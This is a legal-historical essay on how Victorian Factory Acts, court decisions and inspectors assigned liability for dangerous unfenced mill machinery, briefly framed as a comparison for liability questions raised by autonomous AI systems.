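# How nineteenth-century machine guarding law assigned liability for dangerous machinery, and what it offers for autonomous AI systems

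## Powered factories, their injuries and the legal ideas needed to follow them

Machine guarding law is the part of factory law that requires the occupier, the person or firm running a factory, to keep people away from dangerous moving parts. In Britain it began with the Factory Act of 1844, which required occupiers to fence such parts by putting a casing or rail around them or placing them where nobody could touch them. A worker who lost a hand in a machine could still expect little or nothing from the courts. Parliament did not introduce no-fault compensation until 1897, when it gave injured workers a fixed payment without requiring them to prove that anyone had done wrong.

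An autonomous AI system chooses and carries out actions without a person approving each one, so it can do harm through an act that nobody directed. Legislators then have to decide whether the loss falls on the organisation that built the system, the organisation that deployed it, or the person it harmed. Victorian judges and politicians faced an earlier form of this question with machines that kept moving whatever the people beside them did.

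### From the engine to the machine

A textile mill typically had one engine or water-wheel that drove many machines through mill-gearing, the shafts, wheels, drums and pulleys that carried the power. William Fairbairn, who had designed and equipped mills for nearly fifty years, described the system in *Treatise on Mills and Millwork* (1863). The engine turned an upright shaft that rose through the building. On each floor, toothed wheels passed the motion to a horizontal shaft, which millwrights assembled from short lengths coupled end to end and mounted on brackets along the wall or under the ceiling beams. In most mills this line of shafting ran the whole length of the building. One that Fairbairn described was 220 feet long and so slender that one end made roughly a full turn before the other began to move. Leather straps ran from pulleys and drums on the shaft to the individual machines.

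Each machine had its own means of stopping. Fairbairn thought the best was the fast and loose pulley, a pair of pulleys set side by side on the machine's spindle, with one fixed to the spindle and the other free to spin on it. The machine ran when the strap was on the fixed pulley. To stop it, the worker pushed a forked lever that slid the strap onto the free pulley. The spindle then stood still, but the strap, the free pulley and the overhead shaft kept moving.

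A worker could stop her own machine but not the shaft that drove it. Cotton and silk mills had once put a clutch where each room's shafting joined the upright shaft, so that someone could cut off a whole room in an emergency. Fairbairn reported that these clutches tended to increase accidents, in which he seems to have included wrecked machinery as well as injuries. Disengaging them took too long, and parts broke when people tried to put a room back into gear with the engine at full speed. Builders switched to a permanent connection, with a signal from each room to the engine-house. Rescuing anyone caught on a shaft then depended on the signal getting through and on somebody stopping the power to the entire mill.

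People also had to go near the shafts to oil the bearings. Fairbairn complained that mills generally gave this job to the most negligent and untidy person in the place.

### How the machines hurt people

In September 1841 William Dodd, a former mill worker crippled by the work, began touring the manufacturing towns to collect accident histories for Lord Ashley, the leading parliamentary campaigner for factory reform. *Compassion Without Compensation* (Raw, 2013), a legal history of Victorian workplace injury, summarises his findings. Some of the disabilities came from standing for long hours as a child. Machinery caused the rest, which followed a few patterns.

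A turning shaft would wind up anything loose that touched it. Catherine Gunning, a weaver, was combing her long hair upwards in a small room when a shaft above her caught it. The shaft pulled her up, broke her arms, tore off her scalp and killed her.

Toothed wheels drew in workers' hands. Dodd's sister, tired and sleepy at work, lost most of the use of one hand in an uncovered wheel. Her employers paid her ten shillings, less than a penny for each day she was away. The following week a man lost two fingers in the same machine, which was still uncovered.

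Cleaning was especially dangerous because mills had it done while the machines were running. A Leeds surgeon, Samuel Smith, told Dodd that children working near open machinery were bound to push one another, and that those who cleaned it in motion sometimes lost whole arms. The spinning mule was a particular hazard because children swept up waste cotton under its long moving carriage, which rolled out from the frame on wheels to stretch the thread and then rolled back. On 6 March 1865 Joseph Foden, aged about thirteen, was sweeping under a mule at Quarry Bank Mill in Cheshire when the returning carriage crushed his head against the roller beam.

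Power looms could injure people who were not touching them. A loom raises half of its lengthwise threads and lowers the other half, a shuttle shoots through the gap, and then the two sets change places. If a thread broke, the sets could fail to pass each other and block the shuttle. The shuttle then flew out, usually towards the worker at the next loom. Dodd recorded two people in Stockport who each lost an eye this way.

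Deaths were fairly rare given the size of the industry. Raw puts the recorded figure at about forty-five a year up to 1867, and the textile mills alone employed about 1.3 million people in the second half of the century. Recorded deaths later passed 400 a year, but much of that rise came from wider reporting rules. The death figures leave out most of the harm, because workers more often lost a finger, hand or eye and could no longer earn a full wage.

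The best-known single accident is older than any of these. John Brown's *A Memoir of Robert Blincoe, an Orphan Boy* tells the story of a child whom the St Pancras workhouse in London sent to Lowdham Mill, near Nottingham, in 1799. About two years later, Blincoe saw a machine injure Mary Richards, a workhouse girl of nine or ten. She tended a drawing frame, which stretches cotton fibres into an even strand. It was driven by a shaft that ran underneath, about a foot from the floor. One evening, as she was taking the weights off the frame, the shaft caught her apron, pulled her in and whirled her round, breaking her arms and legs. Blincoe shouted for someone to stop the wheels, but in Brown's account nobody did. The water driving the mill was low that evening, and the shaft stopped when her body jammed between it and the floor. She lived, and went back to work in the same mill on crutches, "without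 a shilling indemnity from the parish, or the owners of the mill".

The *Memoir* is a campaigning work. Brown was a radical journalist gathering material for the movement to shorten children's hours, and he took down Blincoe's recollections in 1822, some twenty years after the accident. The radical publisher Richard Carlile first printed them in 1828, and the trade unionist John Doherty reissued them in 1832 with a preface comparing cotton mills to the slave trade. Brown wrote that every bone in the girl's body was broken, which cannot be literally true, since she survived. There are still reasons to believe the core of the story. Brown said that he had read Blincoe's account to other people who had worked in the same conditions and that they confirmed it. He also recorded things that did not help his cause, including that Richards was the only St Pancras child crippled at Lowdham and that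 the owners treated the children humanely compared with Blincoe's next master. Forty years after the accident, Dodd repeatedly came across others of the same kind, involving loose clothing and an open shaft, though he too was working for a campaigner.

### What "self-acting" meant

Victorian engineers called a machine self-acting if it ran without a person guiding each movement. Fairbairn applied the word to corn mills in which elevators and screws carried the grain from one process to the next. The most famous example was the self-acting mule, which Richard Roberts of Manchester patented in 1825. On the older mule, a skilled spinner pushed the carriage back and controlled the winding of the thread by hand, while Roberts's machine did both by power. One mill-owner near Stockport told the government's factory commissioners in the 1830s that self-acting mules would let him do without nearly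 forty men and save £50 a week in wages.

These machines were automated only in a limited sense. They ran without continuous direction but made no decisions. The maker fixed the order of their movements in the gears and cams, and workers still had to feed them, join broken threads and shift the strap. The machines could not distinguish cotton from a child's sleeve. Even when a shuttle flew out of a loom, a broken thread and its own speed determined its path.

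Most of the danger in a factory machine was in a known place, which made it easier to regulate. An inspector could look at a stationary wheel and see where a hand would go in, so a statute could require the occupier to cover the wheel. An autonomous AI system selects its actions as it goes, often in circumstances its builder never saw, so it is much harder to identify in advance what needs guarding.

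### Fines, damages and the grounds of liability

The law could respond to a dangerous machine with a fine or with damages. A fine is a criminal penalty. An inspector prosecutes the occupier for leaving a wheel unguarded, and the occupier pays even if the wheel has hurt nobody. Damages are a civil remedy, paid to an injured worker who successfully sues the occupier. Some fines under the 1844 Act also went to the injured worker, though Raw judges the sums inadequate.

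An injured person needs a legal ground to win damages. The usual one is negligence, which is liability for harm caused by failing to take the care a reasonable person would take. A manager who has been told twice that a strap over a passageway is fraying, and leaves it running until it snaps and hits someone, has been negligent.

Strict liability is liability without proof of carelessness. If the law imposed it for boilers, a mill-owner would have to pay for injuries from an explosion even if a competent engineer had examined the boiler the day before and found nothing wrong.

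Vicarious liability concerns who pays for somebody else's fault. It makes an employer liable to others for wrongs its workers commit in the course of their work, so a mill whose carter carelessly runs over a pedestrian while delivering cloth must compensate the pedestrian. (For most of the century the courts refused to apply this when the injured person was a fellow worker.)

Mary Richards's accident shows why the choice among these rules matters. Under negligence, she would have had to prove that a reasonable mill-owner would have boxed in a shaft a foot from the floor, in a room where girls worked in aprons. If there had been a cover and an overseer had carelessly left it off, vicarious liability would have made the owners liable for the overseer's carelessness, if it covered her at all. Under strict liability, she would have had to prove only that their shaft injured her. A fine could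 have punished the owners severely without giving her any money to live on.

### The Acts from 1802 to 1901

The main statutes, including two on compensation that stand outside the Factory Acts proper, were these:

- 1802, Health and Morals of Apprentices Act: a twelve-hour day, no night work and some schooling for apprentices in textile mills.
- 1819, Cotton Mills and Factories Act: no children under nine in cotton mills, and a twelve-hour day up to sixteen.
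- 1825 and 1831, two further cotton mill Acts: a shorter Saturday, then a ban on night work under twenty-one.
- 1833, Factories Act: limits on the hours of under-eighteens in most powered textile mills, and the first government inspectors.
- 1844, Factories Act: the first duty to fence machinery, and limits on women's hours.
- 1847, Factories Act: a ten-hour day for women and young persons.
- 1856, Factories Act: a narrower duty to fence mill-gearing.
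- 1864 and 1867, Factory Acts Extension Acts: factory regulation for trades outside textiles, from match-making to bakeries.
- 1878, Factory and Workshop Act: a single Act in place of the earlier ones.
- 1880, Employers' Liability Act: a wider right for workers to sue, in specified situations.
- 1897, Workmen's Compensation Act: no-fault compensation in the more dangerous industries.
- 1901, Factory and Workshop Act: a second consolidation, and the main factory statute until 1937.

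The Acts before 1844 dealt mainly with working hours and the employment of children, and mill-owners widely ignored the earliest. The 1802 Act required every mill to display a copy, but Brown reports that Blincoe, who grew up in cotton mills, did not hear of it until eleven or twelve years after it passed.

Lord Ashley proposed machine safety measures in 1833, but the government saw no need to protect adult workers and left the measures out of the *Factories Act 1833*. Edwin Chadwick, one of the royal commissioners who had investigated the mills that year, had also tried to make employers pay half wages to injured workers. The Act provided for surgeons' certificates of age, about two hours of schooling a day for the youngest workers, and lime-washed walls, but not for fencing. One section dealt with accidents to the engine, main shafting and main gearing, but its purpose was to let mills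 make up lost production. If such a breakdown cost the mill three hours or more, the occupier could work the under-eighteens an extra hour a day for the next twelve working days. The Act also created four inspectors who could enter any working mill by day or night and question the people in it, but for more than ten years they had no fencing duty to enforce.

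## What had to be fenced and what counted as dangerous

The UK Parliament's *Factories Act 1844*, which took effect on 1 October of that year, introduced the fencing duty. Section 21 required occupiers to keep "securely fenced" every part of the engine or water-wheel, and every fly-wheel (the heavy wheel that steadies an engine's motion) connected directly to either. It also covered all parts of the mill-gearing and every hoist near which children or young persons under eighteen were liable to pass or work. *Household Words*, Charles Dickens's weekly magazine, quoted the list in an 1856 article that Dickens Journals Online reproduces.

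Every factory had to display a notice summarising these duties. The magazine printed the notice in another article, available on Dickens Journals Online. According to the notice, occupiers also had to fence the edge of the wheel-race, the channel in which a water-wheel turned, and nobody could remove a fence while the part behind it was moving.

Looms, mules and other working machines were not on the list. They came under section 43, which the Lancashire MP Colonel Wilson Patten explained in an 1856 debate (Hansard, *Factories Bill*). If an inspector wanted a machine fenced, the occupier could take the dispute to arbitrators, who decided whether it needed a fence and of what kind. The occupier had no such recourse for gearing and had to fence it however unlikely anyone was to touch it.

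The 1844 Act therefore covered dangerous machinery in two ways. It listed machinery that always had to be fenced, so nobody had to prove that a particular fly-wheel was dangerous or wait for an inspector to notice it. It also had a general category that could cover machines the draftsmen had not thought of, but the occupier had no duty to fence one until an inspector had visited and objected. If an open cog-wheel on a loom cut off a weaver's finger before then, the occupier had not broken the fencing law.

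Patten thought this was the wrong way round because the machines were, in his view, a thousand times more dangerous than the gearing. His opponent Cobbett, the MP for Oldham, described how it had come about. In 1841 the inspectors had questioned more than a hundred mill-owners, managers, surgeons, machine-makers and workers. All agreed that upright shafts needed boxing in, as did horizontal shafts less than six or seven feet from the floor. The Bill's drafters then found it very hard to separate the parts that needed a fence from those that could safely go without. In the end they listed all the gearing, without the height limit the witnesses had suggested.

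Patten believed that the whole United Kingdom had seen fewer than twenty arbitrations or disputes over machines in six years, and he took this as proof that the procedure ran smoothly. The low number could equally mean that inspectors seldom asked for machines to be fenced, and he gave no figure for how often they did. In a later debate recorded in Hansard, Cobbett pointed out that if the arbitrators found a machine dangerous, the Act provided no way to enforce their award.

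### Narrowing the list in 1856 and rebuilding it in 1878

The Factory Act of 1856 removed some gearing from the list of parts that always had to be fenced. Mill-owners had campaigned for the change after a court held that they had to fence even shafts that ran above their workers' reach. The automatic duty now covered only gearing that children, young persons and women were liable to touch, in passing or in their ordinary work. The remaining gearing came under the notice and arbitration procedure that already applied to machines.

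Women were added late to Patten's Bill, which at first mentioned only children and young persons. Patten thought the extra word superfluous because women always worked alongside children, but Cobbett knew of factories where they did not, and the government advised Patten to give way. The Court of Exchequer had read the 1844 Act as protecting workers of every age, but Cobbett's attempt to extend the clause to "any" person lost by 169 votes to 33. Lord Stanley argued that employers could expect more caution from a skilled adult than from a child. In the Lords, the Earl of Shaftesbury (the former Lord Ashley) replied that half-grown lads just over eighteen were as exposed to gearing as anybody, as Hansard records.

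The UK Parliament's *Factory and Workshop Act 1878* dropped this distinction. Section 5 again required occupiers to protect every person employed from every part of the mill-gearing, either by fencing the part securely or by having it "in such position or of such construction" that it was equally safe without a fence. A shaft close under a high ceiling might qualify by position, and a wheel with its teeth enclosed in the machine's frame might qualify by construction.

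To meet the alternative, a part had to be as safe for everybody in the factory as a fence would have made it. A shaft too high for a weaver to reach did not qualify if a man had to climb up to oil it. The alternative did not apply to fly-wheels, engines, water-wheels or hoists, which needed an actual fence. Occupiers also had to keep all fencing "constantly maintained in an efficient state" while the parts were in motion for manufacturing, so a guard that had been taken off did not count.

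Section 6 set out the notice procedure for other power-driven machinery, including driving straps. An inspector who thought a part was unfenced and likely to injure someone served a notice on the occupier, who had seven days to demand arbitration. Each side appointed a skilled arbitrator, and the two had twenty-one days to decide. If they disagreed, an umpire decided. If the arbitrators or umpire found that fencing the part was "unnecessary or impossible", the notice lapsed and the government paid the costs. Otherwise the occupier had to put up the fence and pay for the arbitration. The 1878 Act also closed the gap Cobbett had found by making occupiers who ignored an award liable to a fine.

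An occupier could therefore defeat a notice by showing that nobody could fence the machine. That defence disappeared in the 1890s.

The next three sections dealt with dangers that a fence around moving parts would not remove:

- Section 7 applied the notice procedure to vats and pans of hot liquid or molten metal near which children or young persons worked or passed.
- Section 8 applied it to grindstones that were cracked or badly mounted.
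- Section 9 used no notice. It banned children from cleaning any machinery while power was moving it, and young persons and women from cleaning mill-gearing in motion. None of them could work between the fixed and moving parts of a self-acting machine, which is where the mule at Quarry Bank had killed Joseph Foden thirteen years earlier.

### All dangerous parts

In 1891 Parliament repealed sections 6, 7 and 8 and added a few words to section 5, which had covered every part of the mill-gearing, so that it also covered "all dangerous parts of the machinery". Redgrave and Scrivener noted in their 1895 edition of the standard handbook to the Factory Acts that the requirement to fence dangerous machinery had become absolute.

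The amendment applied the same duty to the general category as to the fixed list. An occupier had to find the dangerous parts of his machines and fence them before anybody complained. He could no longer call for arbitrators or plead that fencing was impossible. If he and the inspector disagreed about whether a part was dangerous, a court would decide, usually after the machine had been running unfenced for some time and perhaps after it had hurt someone. The old procedure was slow and left gaps, but under it occupiers had known in advance what they had to do.

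The UK Parliament kept a form of notice for other hazards. Its *Factory and Workshop Act 1891* let the Home Secretary certify a machine or process as dangerous to health, life or limb. The chief inspector could then propose special rules or measures for that factory, as long as they were "reasonably practicable". If the occupier objected within twenty-one days, the dispute could go to arbitration.

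An Act of 1895 made smaller changes, which Redgrave and Scrivener set out. Machinery had to be safe for everyone "employed or working" in the factory, which seems to include people the occupier did not employ. Fences had to stay in place whenever the parts were moving for any purpose, except during repairs or when the parts had to be exposed for cleaning, oiling or adjustment. The Act also barred young persons from cleaning dangerous parts in motion. For that rule, a part counted as dangerous if an inspector had notified the occupier that it was, unless the occupier proved otherwise.

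Section 10 of the 1901 Act put these rules in the form that lasted until 1937. It required every dangerous part of the machinery and every part of the mill-gearing to be either securely fenced or as safe, by position or construction, as it would be if fenced. Since 1895 magistrates had been able to prohibit the use of a dangerous machine, and the Act let them do the same for any part of the works or plant, including boilers. The barrister William Bowstead, who published *The Law Relating to Factories and Workshops* in November 1901, listed this among the Act's main changes.

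### How the courts defined danger

The 1891 amendment did not define "dangerous" or say what "machinery" covered. Under a rule of legal interpretation, general words beside a list cover only things of the same kind as those listed. Section 5 listed engines, wheels and gearing, so an occupier could argue that "machinery" meant only the equipment that supplied and carried power. The court in *Redgrave v Lloyd* (1895) rejected that reading and held that the word covered all the operative machinery in a factory. The narrower reading would have left looms and saws with no fencing rule, because Parliament had just repealed section 6.

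*Hindle v Birtwistle* (1897) set the test for dangerous machinery. The question was whether a loom was dangerous if its shuttle could fly out. Two of William Dodd's Stockport weavers had each lost an eye in such accidents. The injured weaver in *Hindle* probably did not win damages, although Lord Shepherd, a Labour peer, told the House of Lords in 1963 that the weaver had. The case that opened the way to such claims came a year later than *Hindle*.

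The Court of Appeal's *John Summers & Sons Ltd v Frost* (1954) quotes the key passages from Mr Justice Wills's judgment. The test was whether, "in the ordinary course of human affairs", people could reasonably expect danger from using the machinery without protection. A court had to consider that the worker in charge might be careless, and how often this was likely to happen. Wills added that one accident did not prove a machine dangerous.

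So an occupier could not argue in defence that a careful worker could use the machine safely. If weavers could be expected to make mistakes that sent shuttles flying, their mistakes were part of the danger. The royal commissioners of 1833 had reasoned in much the same way, in a passage that Cobbett read out in 1856. They said employers should presume that children would be careless and guard against it. They thought an accident to an adult was itself evidence that he had been as careful as he could be, because people do not lose limbs on purpose. Lord Stanley's argument about skilled adults had prevailed in Parliament in 1856, but the courts had now adopted something closer to the commissioners' view, and for workers of every age.

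### Why lawyers called the duty absolute

A person breaks an absolute duty whenever the required result is missing, however careful he has been. In *Davies v Thomas Owen & Co* (1919), workers had to cut logs that were too large for a circular saw with its guards on, so the employer removed the guards with their consent, and someone was hurt. The jury found that fencing the saw securely was not commercially practicable, but the court held that this made no difference. Lord Shepherd summarised the case in a later debate, recorded in Hansard as *The Factories Act 1961 Section 14(2)*.

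The House of Lords, then the highest court, confirmed the point in *John Summers & Sons v Frost* (1955). By then the UK's *Factories Act 1937* had replaced the 1901 Act. The 1937 Act dealt separately with engines, transmission machinery (the old mill-gearing) and, in section 14, every dangerous part of any other machinery. Occupiers had to fence engines and transmission shafts whether or not anyone could show they were dangerous, but section 14 applied only if someone established that the part was dangerous.

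Frost was a maintenance fitter at a steelworks near Chester, with twenty-five years' experience. On 27 November 1951 he was grinding the end of a four-inch piece of metal on a power-driven grindstone that turned about 1,450 times a minute. A hood covered the top and back of the stone, and a rest at the front supported the work. Between them, six or seven inches of the stone were exposed for grinding. The metal flicked forward and trapped his thumb against the stone.

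The trial judge dismissed Frost's claim. He accepted that a spinning grindstone was dangerous, but thought that the hood and rest fenced it securely. He said the company could have covered it completely, "but then it would be no use as a machine". Two of the three appeal judges found for Frost. The third, Lord Justice Somervell, thought it surprising that Parliament should have made it a crime to use a grindstone. He said almost any machine could hurt a finger, just as a lorry would injure a man who stepped out in front of it. The stone was an ordinary type, and there was no evidence that it had caused an accident before.

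The company appealed to the House of Lords and lost. The official report of *John Summers & Sons Ld. v Frost* (1955) lists "Compliance with Act rendering machine unusable" among its subjects. The company had to fence the exposed part of the stone if it was dangerous, even if nobody could then grind anything on it.

*John Summers and Sons Ltd v Frost*, a published case note, summarizes how the judges reached their first conclusion, that the stone was dangerous. They kept the *Hindle* test, which two of them expressed as whether the part was a reasonably foreseeable cause of injury. Viscount Simonds said a court could not consider only the skilled and careful man who never relaxed his vigilance. Lord Reid said an employer had to allow for possible lapses.

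"Absolute" therefore describes only part of the duty. Foresight still mattered in deciding whether a part was dangerous, so an occupier was not liable for every injury that a machine caused. Once a court had found the part dangerous, the occupier's care and the cost of a guard were irrelevant. Statute excused a mine-owner, but not a factory occupier, if avoiding the breach was not reasonably practicable. The House of Lords accepted this excuse in *Coltness Iron Co v Sharp* (1938), summarised in the case notes in *Health and Safety* (2018), where repairers had exposed dangerous gearing for only a few minutes to test it.

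Factories went on using saws and grindstones, and the government adjusted the law to allow this. After *Davies*, it made regulations that limited the duty for circular saws to what was practicable. Regulations for grindstones took much longer. In 1963, eight years after *Frost*, the government told the Lords that it would shortly circulate draft regulations on abrasive wheels. Until it made those regulations, a factory that ground metal on a partly exposed wheel seems to have been breaking the Act just by doing its ordinary work.

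### Parts that flew out

The duty to fence was strict about preventing a worker's hand from touching a machine, but from 1946 it gave no protection against pieces flying out. In *Nicholls v F. Austin (Leyton), Limited* (1946), a circular saw threw a fragment of wood that hit its operator in the eye. She lost her case in the House of Lords, where Lord Simonds said that the purpose of a fence was "to keep the worker out, not to keep the machine or its product in".

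The judges based this on the text of section 14. The 1937 Act had added a proviso for machines that could not have a fixed guard, which allowed the occupier to fit a device that automatically prevented the operator "from coming into contact with that part" instead. The judges reasoned that if preventing contact satisfied the section, contact must be the danger the section was about.

*Carroll v Andrew Barclay & Sons* extended the rule from material to the machine itself. A driving belt had snapped and lashed over a five-foot fence at a worker. The House of Lords reasoned that any machine may break, so if occupiers had to fence against breakage, all machinery would count as dangerous. It read the Act as dealing with the risks of a machine in normal motion.

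In *Close v Steel Company of Wales* (1961), the bit of an electric drill shattered and a piece entered the worker's eye. The majority of the House said that section 14 imposed no duty to guard against flying pieces, even if the employer could foresee them. Lord Denning, who dissented on this point, later noted that the remark was unnecessary to the decision, because the judges had also found that the drill was not dangerous.

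The courts took the idea of contact further in the *Sparrow* case. Leslie Sparrow was smoothing a petrol cap on a lathe when his scraper caught the spinning jaws that held the cap, throwing his hand against another part of the machine. In the Court of Appeal's *Sparrow v Fairey Aviation Company Ltd* (1961), Lord Justice Sellers thought it would be strange if "secure" fencing did not protect a man using the tool his job required. The House of Lords found for the employer in 1962 because only the tool, not his hand, had touched the dangerous part.

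Judges were among the sharpest critics of these decisions. In the Lords debate of 1963, Denning called the law "illogical, inconsistent and absurd". He described a woodworking machine whose cutters turned 4,000 times a minute and sometimes flew off, injuring or killing people nearby. He and his colleagues in the Court of Appeal had held in 1953 that such a machine needed a fence, and he considered it just as dangerous as a saw that cut fingers.

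There was also good reason to think the House had misread the 1937 Act. Ministers, unions and employers had agreed the proviso to deal with machines such as power presses, which a worker must be able to reach into between strokes. Nobody told Parliament that the proviso would reduce protection. Viscount Hailsham, who answered for the government, noted that neither the lawyers nor the judges in *Nicholls* seemed to have realised that the proviso's words were less than ten years old. *Carroll* concerned transmission machinery, to which the proviso did not apply. Lord Reid thought the House would probably have decided differently under the old Act. But the House treated its own past decisions as binding, so only legislation could undo them.

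Reid and Hailsham nevertheless defended the distinction on practical grounds. Reid said that one could almost always see at a glance where a fence was needed to keep people out, but that it was much harder to tell which machines would break or throw things unless they had already done so. Hailsham argued that a fence was often the wrong remedy, since a bursting fly-wheel would go through a wall, and a worker who had to watch a drill needed goggles or a transparent shield. Looms still caused about a hundred shuttle accidents a year, and inspectors, employers and workers had studied the problem at length without finding a guard that would stop every shuttle.

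These arguments are better than the ones in *Nicholls*, but they support using a different kind of safeguard more than having none. By Hailsham's figures, about 2,500 of some 32,000 machinery accidents a year involved something flying out. Workers injured this way could still sue if they could prove negligence. Lord Douglas of Barloch, a solicitor who had asked the government in 1961 to change the law, compared this to giving a dog its first bite, because somebody usually had to be hurt before anyone could show that the employer should have known of the danger. Shepherd wanted Parliament to restore the general duty and exempt particular machines where fencing was impracticable. The government preferred to make separate regulations for each type of machine, and Shepherd withdrew his motion.

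## How inspectors enforced the duty and whom they charged

Factory inspectors enforced the fencing duty by prosecuting offenders before local magistrates. Earlier, under the *Factories Act 1833*, inspectors could make rules for the mills, hold their own hearings and send people to prison. In 1844 the UK Parliament created the fencing duty and, in the same Act, ended inspectors' power to act as magistrates and most of their power to make rules. They then had to convince a magistrate that an occupier had broken the law.

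The 1844 Act gave inspectors and their deputies, the sub-inspectors, wide powers to gather evidence. They could enter any part of a factory at any hour when people were working there, and in daytime any place they had reason to think was a factory. They could bring a constable and the certifying surgeon, a local doctor whom the inspector appointed to certify children's ages. They could question in private anyone they found in the factory or who had worked there in the past two months, and make the witness sign a declaration that the answers were true. Anyone who refused to answer, hid a child or knowingly delayed an inspector at the door was guilty of obstruction.

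Cawood (2020), in *Corruption and the Public Service Ethos in Mid-Victorian Administration*, credits Leonard Horner, the best-known of the inspectors, with drafting the Act, which abolished the inspectors' judicial powers.

The men who used these powers varied in quality. According to Cawood, the first four inspectors routinely stayed and dined with mill-owners and borrowed their carriages, partly because they had to pay their travelling costs out of their salaries. Thomas Howell, one of the four, called the deputies "a sort of factory police", but in the 1830s one of Horner's deputies was slow to account for fines he had collected and another seems to have pocketed some. Horner also complained in 1858 that it was very hard to find a constable who was "not under local influence". Standards in the Factory Office did improve, and by 1856 it was one of only four departments that tested applicants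 for junior posts in ten of twelve possible subjects.

### From the accident to the fine

The UK's Factory and Workshop Act 1878 restated the inspectors' powers and set out how a prosecution worked. An inspector might find an unguarded wheel on a routine visit. Workers could also report one to him, since every factory had to display his name and address at the entrance.

The occupier had to send written notice to the inspector and the certifying surgeon after any accident that killed a worker. He had to report an injury only if it kept the worker away for more than forty-eight hours and was caused by power-driven machinery, hot liquid or metal, an explosion, or an escape of gas or steam. The fine for failing to report was up to £5.

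The surgeon then had to visit the factory as soon as he could, investigate the cause and report to the inspector within twenty-four hours. He had the same powers as an inspector for this purpose, and could also enter the room where the injured person was lying. The government paid him between three and ten shillings. The occupier also paid him to examine the factory's children, so he was not wholly independent. The Act disqualified him only if he had a financial interest in the factory.

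The inspector collected his own evidence by questioning the workers. The 1878 Act let them refuse to answer anything that might incriminate them, a protection missing from the questioning powers of 1844. This was awkward in fencing cases because the worker who knew how a guard had come off had often removed it himself and could be fined.

The inspector began the prosecution by laying an information, a formal accusation, before the magistrates, usually within a limit of two months from the offence. Parliament had made this stage easier by letting him describe the offence in the words of the Act and name the firm by its usual title, without having to work out who legally owned it. An occupier who relied on an exception had to prove it.

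The magistrates heard the case without a jury. Under section 81 they could fine the occupier up to £10 for not keeping the factory in conformity with the Act, even if nobody had been hurt. They could also order him to put up the fence by a certain date and fine him up to £1 for each day he was late.

The order was often the more useful of the two, because section 88 capped the fines for a continuing offence. An occupier who had left a wheel unguarded for a year before the inspector laid an information still paid no more than the maximum for one offence. The penalties for obstruction were also oddly low. An occupier whose gatekeeper delayed the inspector in daytime while somebody put the guards back risked a £5 fine, half of what he risked by letting the inspector in to find the machinery unguarded.

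The National Archives' *Reports of Inspectors of Factories* reproduces a page from the inspectors' list of prosecutions in 1862, which shows how small a routine case could be. On 20 September, Mary Jones, from near Bridgend in Glamorganshire, answered a summons before three magistrates in the town hall for employing three young persons after six in the evening. The prosecution withdrew two of the cases after she agreed to pay the costs, and she paid a £1 penalty and £1 in costs. Her offence concerned working hours, but fencing cases went before the same kind of court.

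### Mill-owners on the bench

In mill towns, some of those magistrates were mill-owners. Raw recounts that Henry Morley, who wrote about factory accidents for *Household Words*, reported failed prosecutions before benches that included them. Horner once had to prosecute an employer who was himself a magistrate. The writer Harriet Martineau, who took the manufacturers' side, replied that mill-owning magistrates were men of the highest respectability and could judge fairly.

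Even if she was right that they were honest, the difficulty remained. A man who had walked under an open shaft in his own mill for twenty years could sincerely believe that his neighbour's shaft was harmless. He also knew that if he convicted the neighbour, the inspector might visit his mill next.

The 1878 Act barred only the occupier and his father, sons and brothers from hearing a case about his factory. His cousins, father-in-law, customers and neighbouring mill owners could still sit. Where a district had a salaried magistrate, he could hear cases alone in place of the lay justices. Some benches probably had no manufacturers on them. A clergyman was one of the two magistrates who heard a case at Newbridge four days after Mary Jones's case.

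The appeal rules made sympathetic magistrates even more helpful to the occupier. A person aggrieved by a conviction or order could appeal to quarter sessions, a higher court of the county's justices. The Act does not seem to have given the inspector a similar appeal when magistrates dismissed his case, though either side might be able to take a point of law to the senior judges.

### Who answered for the offence

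The occupier was first in line to be charged. Section 81 made him liable because the factory did not conform to the Act, so the inspector did not have to show that the occupier had known about the open wheel or been careless.

Section 86 also made the person who had actually committed the offence liable. A workman or manager who had taken off a guard was liable to the same fine as the occupier.

Section 87 let the occupier have the person he blamed brought before the court at the same hearing. If the occupier proved that he had used due diligence to enforce the Act, and that the other person had committed the offence without his knowledge, consent or connivance, the magistrates convicted the other person and the occupier paid nothing. An inspector had to charge the offender directly if he was satisfied of all this when he discovered the offence, and also found that the offender had disobeyed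 the occupier's orders.

Due diligence therefore cleared the occupier only if there was another offender to convict. If a wheel was open because nobody had ever covered it, or because a guard that looked sound had fallen off by itself, there was usually nobody else to convict, and he had to pay the fine however careful he had been. The duty was absolute in that sense, but he could pass the punishment on to a subordinate who had caused the breach.

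Section 99 dealt with factories that more than one business used. A small manufacturer might bring his own machine into somebody else's mill, or hire one there, and employ his own people to work it. If he employed children, young persons or women on it, the law treated him as the occupier for any offence committed in relation to them, so liability fell on the person who paid and directed them. The occupier of the building remained responsible for men of eighteen and over, even if they worked for the same manufacturer.

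### The fine after an injury

Section 82 provided a much larger fine, of up to £100, if someone died or suffered bodily injury because the occupier had neglected to fence machinery or maintain its fence. The magistrates set the amount, and the Home Secretary could direct all or part of it to the injured person or the family. The Act called this "penal compensation", but the victim had no right to any of it.

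Section 60 of the 1844 Act had contained a similar fine, but according to Raw, the government's lawyers advised in 1846 that no compensation was payable under that section when the victim had died instantly. The 1878 wording expressly covered deaths.

It also contained an exception that helped occupiers. If an inspector had previously charged the occupier over the same part of the machinery and the magistrates had dismissed the charge, the occupier could not be fined under section 82 for a later injury. This was defensible, since an occupier could reasonably rely on a court that had just told him his machine was lawful. But it meant that one lenient decision removed the largest penalty for a machine, perhaps for as long as it ran. An inspector who prosecuted over a doubtful machine and lost could leave the workers beside it worse off than if he had never brought the case.

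### One accident under the 1878 Act

Suppose that on 1 March 1880 Ann, a nineteen-year-old weaver at a mill run by Holt, loses two fingers between a pair of toothed wheels in the mill-gearing. That morning Pickup, Holt's overlooker, had taken the iron cover off the wheels to grease them and had not put it back. Ann will be off work for weeks, so Holt has to notify the inspector and the surgeon. The inspector has about two months to start a prosecution by laying an information.

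He starts with Holt, who is liable under section 81 for up to £10 because the wheels were uncovered while the mill was running. Because Ann was hurt, he can instead seek up to £100 under section 82.

Holt says that he had forbidden anyone to run the gearing with the cover off, and he has Pickup brought before the court. If Holt proves that he made a real effort to enforce the rule and did not know what Pickup had done, the magistrates convict Pickup and do not fine Holt. If Holt knew that Pickup habitually left covers off, Holt remains liable. He would also remain liable if the gearing had never had a cover, because he would then have nobody else to blame.

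The outcome makes a large difference to Ann because any money for her has to come out of the fine. Pickup is liable to the same £100 fine as Holt, but a bench would probably fine him far less, since £100 is almost a year's wages even if he earns £2 a week. Ann is therefore likely to receive less if Holt has managed his mill well.

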